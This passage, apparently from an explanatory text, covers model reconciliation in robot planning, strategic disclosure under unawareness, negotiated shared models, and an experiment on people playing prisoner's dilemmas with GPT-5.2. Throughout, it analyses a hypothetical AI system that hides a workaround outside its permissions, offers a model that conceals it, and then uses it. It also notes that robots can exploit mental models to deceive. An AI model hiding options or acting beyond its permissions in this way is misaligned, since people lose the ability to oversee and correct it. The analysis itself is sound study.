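A short explanation can also stop working once the person learns more about the robot. Chakraborti and colleagues describe a robot that may topple over unless it tucks in its arm and lowers its body before driving. The person doesn't know about either requirement, or that tucking the arm also lowers the body. "Driving requires a tucked arm" is enough to explain why the robot tucks its arm. But if the person then learns that the body must also be low, they will think the robot has skipped a step. A longer explanation, that driving requires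 a low body and that tucking the arm lowers it, still holds whatever else the person learns about the robot's model.

In block-stacking tests where the two models differed in ten places, the smallest complete explanation contained two or three facts, and the smallest lasting one contained three to five. The search slows as the number of differences grows. On one problem it took 18 seconds with three differences and almost two hours with ten.

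A person can understand a plan without approving of it. Models include goals, so an explanation of the workaround might be that the system's goal doesn't include staying within its permissions. The person would then fully understand the workaround and have a good reason to stop it.

A robot can also avoid the need for an explanation by choosing a plan the person already expects, even if that plan is less efficient. Sreedharan, Kulkarni and Kambhampati (2024), in *Explainable Human-AI Interaction*, cover both approaches and ways to combine them. They also show that a robot can use the same knowledge of a person's mental model to deceive that person.

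### When the system doesn't know what the person thinks

The search above needs *M*<sub>H</sub> as an input, which a real system rarely has. *On Model Reconciliation* (Ho and Tran, 2022) replaces that input with a conversation. In the paper's example, block A sits on block B, and the goal is to have B on A. The robot's plan has four steps: lift A off B, put A down, pick up B and place it on A.

The person objects that one step is enough, because they think the robot can place B on A straight away. The robot answers that it has to be holding B first. The person then suggests two steps, picking up B and placing it on A. The robot answers that it can't pick up a block with another on top, and the person accepts the four-step plan. The robot worked out each error from the plan the person proposed.

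The person can accept or offer a more efficient plan, point to a step they think is impossible, or reply that a correction conflicts with their existing model. The robot tries short explanations before long ones.

The two models can still differ after the person and the robot agree. The person in this example also thinks the robot can lift a block off another block that it isn't resting on. The conversation doesn't reveal this belief because it doesn't affect the best plan. With a different arrangement of blocks, the same belief leads the person to propose an impossible plan, and only then can the robot correct the belief.

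Ho and Tran assume that both sides are truthful, that every message arrives intact, and that both use the same terms for actions and facts. People who work with language models often can't count on shared terms. *Alignment Games* (Subramonyam, Agrawala and Follmer, 2026) gives the example of someone who asks an AI system to make a poster "more visually appealing for a five-year-old". The person wants less text and bolder shapes, but the system produces bright colours and cartoons. If the person replies "make it less childish", the system may change the one thing they liked.

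Subramonyam and colleagues' framework breaks an interpretation into the features that matter, the preferred value of each, the links and limits between them, and their order of importance. A system designing a poster could show that it is working on colour, lettering and imagery. The person could then add the amount of text to the list, or say that the poster should resemble a museum display rather than a birthday invitation. Subramonyam and colleagues built the framework from earlier research and more than 200 hours of discussion, but they have not tested it with users. They don't assume that the interpretation a system displays is the one that produced its output, and the replays of the Mythos 5 incident give some reason to be cautious about that assumption.

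### What mentioning an option does to the game

Truthfulness is a strong assumption when the better-informed side gains from silence. In the delegation example, the system gets a payoff of 4 if it says nothing about the workaround. If it mentions the workaround before the person chooses, both sides play the full game and its expected payoff is only 8/3, so it keeps quiet.

Economists have studied this kind of choice since at least 2007, when Ozbay wrote *Unawareness and strategic announcements in games with uncertainty*. In later work by Filiz-Ozbay, an insurer knows about risks a customer has never thought of and has an incentive to mention only some of them in the contract.

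Francetich and Schipper (2025), in *Rationalizable Screening and Disclosure under Unawareness*, ask when the better-informed party will disclose what it knows. In their model, a client hires a contractor without knowing all the costs the contractor might have. In a simplified version with invented numbers, the job is worth 50 to the client, who makes one offer, which must be a multiple of 10. The contractor's cost is 9, 19 or 29, and the client has never thought of one of these.

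Suppose first that the client knows only about the possible costs of 9 and 19 and thinks they are equally likely. An offer of 20 leaves the client with 30 for certain, while an offer of 10 leaves 40 half the time, so the client offers 20. A contractor whose cost is 29 would refuse.

If someone mentions that the cost could be 29, the client has to decide how likely that is. Suppose the client chooses 40% and splits the remaining 60% equally between the other two costs, which keeps their relative odds the same. Offering 30 now leaves the client 20 for certain, while offering 20 leaves 18 on average and offering 10 leaves 12. The client therefore raises the offer to 30, and every contractor gains from the mention.

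Now suppose the client knows about 19 and 29 but not 9, and follows the same rule.

| Costs the client knows about | Cost the client has never thought of | Offer if nobody mentions it | Offer if someone does | Who gains from mentioning it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 and 19 | 29 | 20 | 30 | Every contractor |
| 19 and 29 | 9 | 30 | 20 | No contractor |

Francetich and Schipper prove the second result in general: if the client is unaware only of lower costs, no contractor brings them up. The first result is less general. Contractors with the high costs that the client is unaware of always want to mention them, but when there are more than three possible costs, some contractors with lower costs may not. Once the high costs are mentioned, the client may focus on them and stop offering terms that suit contractors with low costs.

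An AI system whose payoffs depend on looking efficient would have similar incentives. It would gain by telling a user that some files take much longer to process than others, and lose by telling the user about a faster method they didn't know of.

A speaker also has to predict what the listener will make of a new idea. *Dynamic Awareness* (2020) represents this with a transition rule, which specifies how someone's beliefs can change when they become aware of something. Real listeners may not follow any simple rule. In *Disclosure under Unawareness* (2025), Li and Schipper ran an experiment in which a seller could reveal verifiable facts about two qualities of a product. Theory predicts that sellers reveal everything to buyers who know that both qualities exist, but not to buyers who have never thought of the second. The results fitted the prediction for an unexpected reason. Some sellers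 naively brought up the second quality, which confused the buyers.

Better rules can make disclosure worthwhile. In Piermont's *Iterated Revelation* (2023), a decision maker proposes a new contract each time an expert reveals a new possibility, which gives the expert a reason to continue. In Pram and Schipper's *Efficient Mechanisms under Unawareness* (2025), each party reports what it knows to a mediator, who passes on every possibility raised. The parties then revise their reports until nobody has anything to add. Payments are designed to make honest reports worthwhile, and the outcome is efficient given everything the parties jointly know.

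### Agreeing on a model before bargaining

Two parties can know all the options and still disagree about what each outcome is worth. Clifton (2021) proposes in *Collaborative game specification* that AI systems in this position first agree on one model of their situation and then use it to reach a settlement.

Clifton's example is a version of chicken in which each side has a slightly inaccurate estimate of the payoffs. Each side is willing to accept the equilibrium with the higher total payoff, but they may disagree about which one that is. Let *x* be the total payoff when A gets its way minus the total when B does. If A estimates *x* at +1 and B estimates it at −2, each thinks the other should give way, and they collide. When the errors are independent and equally likely to go in either direction, this happens a quarter of the time.

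Suppose A and B report their estimates and use the average, −0.5. A gives way and they avoid the collision. But A could report +4 instead of +1, which would raise the average to +1 and make B give way. B has the same incentive to exaggerate in the other direction, because each side gains from a shared model that favours it.

Clifton proposes refusing a deal when the two reports are too far apart. If the limit in this example is 5, A's honest report is 3 away from B's and passes. The exaggerated one is 6 away, so B refuses, both act on their own estimates, and they collide. The threat of refusal limits exaggeration, but honest estimates will sometimes differ by more than 5 too, so some negotiations fail even though nobody lied.

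A refusal rule also doesn't protect someone who has overlooked an option. In the delegation example, the system could propose a model with only Ask and Stop. This is the person's own model, so they would have no reason to object. The two would agree on Delegate/Ask, and the system would still gain by using the workaround afterwards.

Clifton points out that a model both sides agree on can be wrong, and that even a correct one may have equilibria in which conflict occurs. Two nuclear powers that both underestimate the chance of a false alarm could agree to keep their weapons on hair-trigger alert.

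### What one conversation changed

People and AI systems can benefit from talking before they play, even without a formal model. Anwar and Georgalos had 234 people play seven repeated prisoner's dilemmas each. Of these people, 180 played with GPT-5.2 and 54 played with one another. The AI started afresh in every game. After each round, the game had an 80% chance of continuing. A player got 30 points if both cooperated, 17 if both defected, 37 for defecting against a cooperator and 0 for cooperating against a defector.

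The first row of the table gives the share of rounds in which participants cooperated. The other rows give the estimated share of participants who followed each strategy.

| | AI, no chat | AI, one chat before each game | AI, chat before every round | Person, chat before every round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Cooperation** | 49% | 84% | 85% | 76% |
| Always defect | 40% | 2% | 6% | 5% |
| Always cooperate | 6% | 14% | 40% | 15% |
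| Tit-for-Tat | 9% | 8% | 0% | 40% |
| Cooperate until the partner defects, then always defect | 40% | 56% | 12% | 28% |
| Other | 5% | 20% | 42% | 12% |

A single chat accounted for almost all of the difference in cooperation. With chat before every round, people cooperated about 8 points more with the AI than with a person, but this gap was only borderline significant and shrank to 3 points in the last three games. We can safely conclude only that people who could talk to the AI did not cooperate less with it than with a person.

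People seem to have reciprocated a human partner's moves but cooperated unconditionally with the AI. The evidence for this is weaker than it appears in the table, because most of these strategies produce the same moves until someone defects. In the two treatments with AI chat, fewer than one round in six came after a defection and so could help distinguish the strategies.

Did the chat correct people's beliefs about the game, or did it help them choose among its equilibria? Participants had to pass a quiz on the rules and payoffs before they started, so they probably understood the game in either case. It has at least two equilibria. A game lasts five rounds on average, so two players who cooperate until the other defects can expect 150 points each, and two who always defect can expect 85. A defector who meets a conditional cooperator expects 37 + 4 × 17 = 105, and the cooperator expects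 68. If *p* is the probability that the partner is a conditional cooperator, cooperating is better when

150*p* + 68(1 − *p*) > 105*p* + 85(1 − *p*),

which means when *p* is above about 27%. Anwar and Georgalos conclude that chat moved people to the better equilibrium by changing what they expected from their partner.

On this view, the chat also corrected a mistake, but about the partner's strategy rather than the game. GPT-5.2 cooperated in the first round of at least 89% of games in every treatment and usually copied the participant's moves after that. Without chat, people cooperated in only 50% to 65% of first rounds. Those who defected to earn more must have thought *p* was below 27%, which was much too low.

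Experience only partly corrected that belief. In the last three games, after participants had repeatedly seen the AI open with cooperation, those without chat still cooperated about 28 points less than those who could talk before every round. Perhaps they knew that the AI would start by cooperating but misjudged how it would respond to defection, like the person who thinks a copying system cooperates with a fixed probability. Chat could have corrected this mistake directly, since 98% of GPT-5.2's contributions before a game stated a rule for how it would play.

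People can cooperate without stating a rule, though. When people chatted with each other, the median message was two words long and 97% of messages contained no rule, but they still cooperated 76% of the time. A simple agreement may have been enough for them, or they may have felt bound by their promises. Nobody asked participants what they expected, so the experiment can't separate these explanations. A follow-up could measure participants' expectations before and after the chat, and compare an AI that only states its rule with one that only proposes to cooperate.

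Anwar and Georgalos also report that speakers kept 94% to 98% of their conditional promises to cooperate but carried out only half of their threats to punish. The figure for threats describes the AI more than the participants, because people wrote only about 14 of the 558 contributions that contained a threat when there was chat before every round. Someone who took the AI's threats literally would have expected more punishment than they got, and this false belief may have helped keep them cooperating.

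The participants without chat also came from a different university than those who chatted with the AI. Anwar and Georgalos don't expect this to matter, and the difference seems unlikely to explain a 35-point gap.

### When an opaque robot does better

These participants lost no points by chatting, but a robot that communicates through its movements usually loses time, because an exaggerated reach that shows which object it is heading for takes longer than a direct one.

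*Should Collaborative Robots be Transparent?* (Sagheb, Gandhi and Losey, 2023) studies a person and a robot who build a tower together and receive the same reward. The robot may be able to reach every block or only the small ones nearby, and the person doesn't know which. The person should add large blocks if the robot is capable, but small blocks if it is limited, because otherwise the tower may fall. Sagheb and colleagues prove that in some cases both kinds of robot, even the capable one, should build the smaller tower, so the person can't tell from the robot's actions which kind it is.

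A robot is opaque if the person ends up with the same belief about it whichever kind of robot it is. A fully opaque robot reveals nothing about its kind, whatever the person does. A rationally opaque robot reveals nothing to a person who acts optimally, but someone who acts suboptimally might find out what it can do.

Opacity is more likely to be best when the interaction is short or the person learns slowly. A simple calculation shows why. Suppose that revealing its type costs the team *c* in each round until the person understands, which takes *k* of the *T* rounds, and that each remaining round is then worth *g* more. Being transparent is worthwhile if

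*g*(*T* − *k*) > *ck*.

If *c* is 2 and *g* is 1, *T* has to be more than three times *k*. Transparency is then worthwhile in tasks longer than three rounds if the person understands after one round, but only in tasks longer than 15 rounds if they need five.

In experiments with 43 people, participants earned higher rewards with opaque robots than with transparent ones when the interaction was short, and they rated the two about equally.

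An opaque robot of this kind does not mislead the person, who keeps their initial beliefs. In the model, those beliefs match the true odds. The result also depends on the shared reward. In the repeated delegation example where the person sees only that the task is finished, the AI system is also opaque, but its opacity makes the person worse off.

### When a correction is worth its cost

The same reasoning applies to corrections in general. A correction is worth making if

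*qgn* > *c*,

where *q* is the probability that it changes what someone does, *g* is the average gain per round from that change, *n* is the number of rounds still to come, and *c* is the cost of explaining.

In a single prisoner's dilemma between selfish players, *q* is zero because each player defects regardless of what they believe about the other. In Ho and Tran's example, the person's remaining error has a *q* of zero for the first arrangement of blocks but not for a later one, so whether to correct it early depends on how likely the later arrangement is to come up. One chat had already brought cooperation to 84%, which left little for further chats to change.

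A person loses by learning about a workaround that neither side would otherwise have thought of. But if the system already knows about the workaround and treats the person as unaware of it, the person gains 8/3 points per task by learning about it, provided the system knows that they have learned. Over ten tasks that is almost 27 points, which would justify a long explanation or several checks of the log.

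The two sides can disagree about whether a correction is worthwhile. In that last case the system loses 4/3 per task, so a system that follows its own payoffs won't volunteer the information, however easy it is to give. The person has to get it from someone who doesn't lose by providing it, such as a developer who publishes a list of the system's permissions. The information also has to arrive early, because *n* counts only the remaining tasks.
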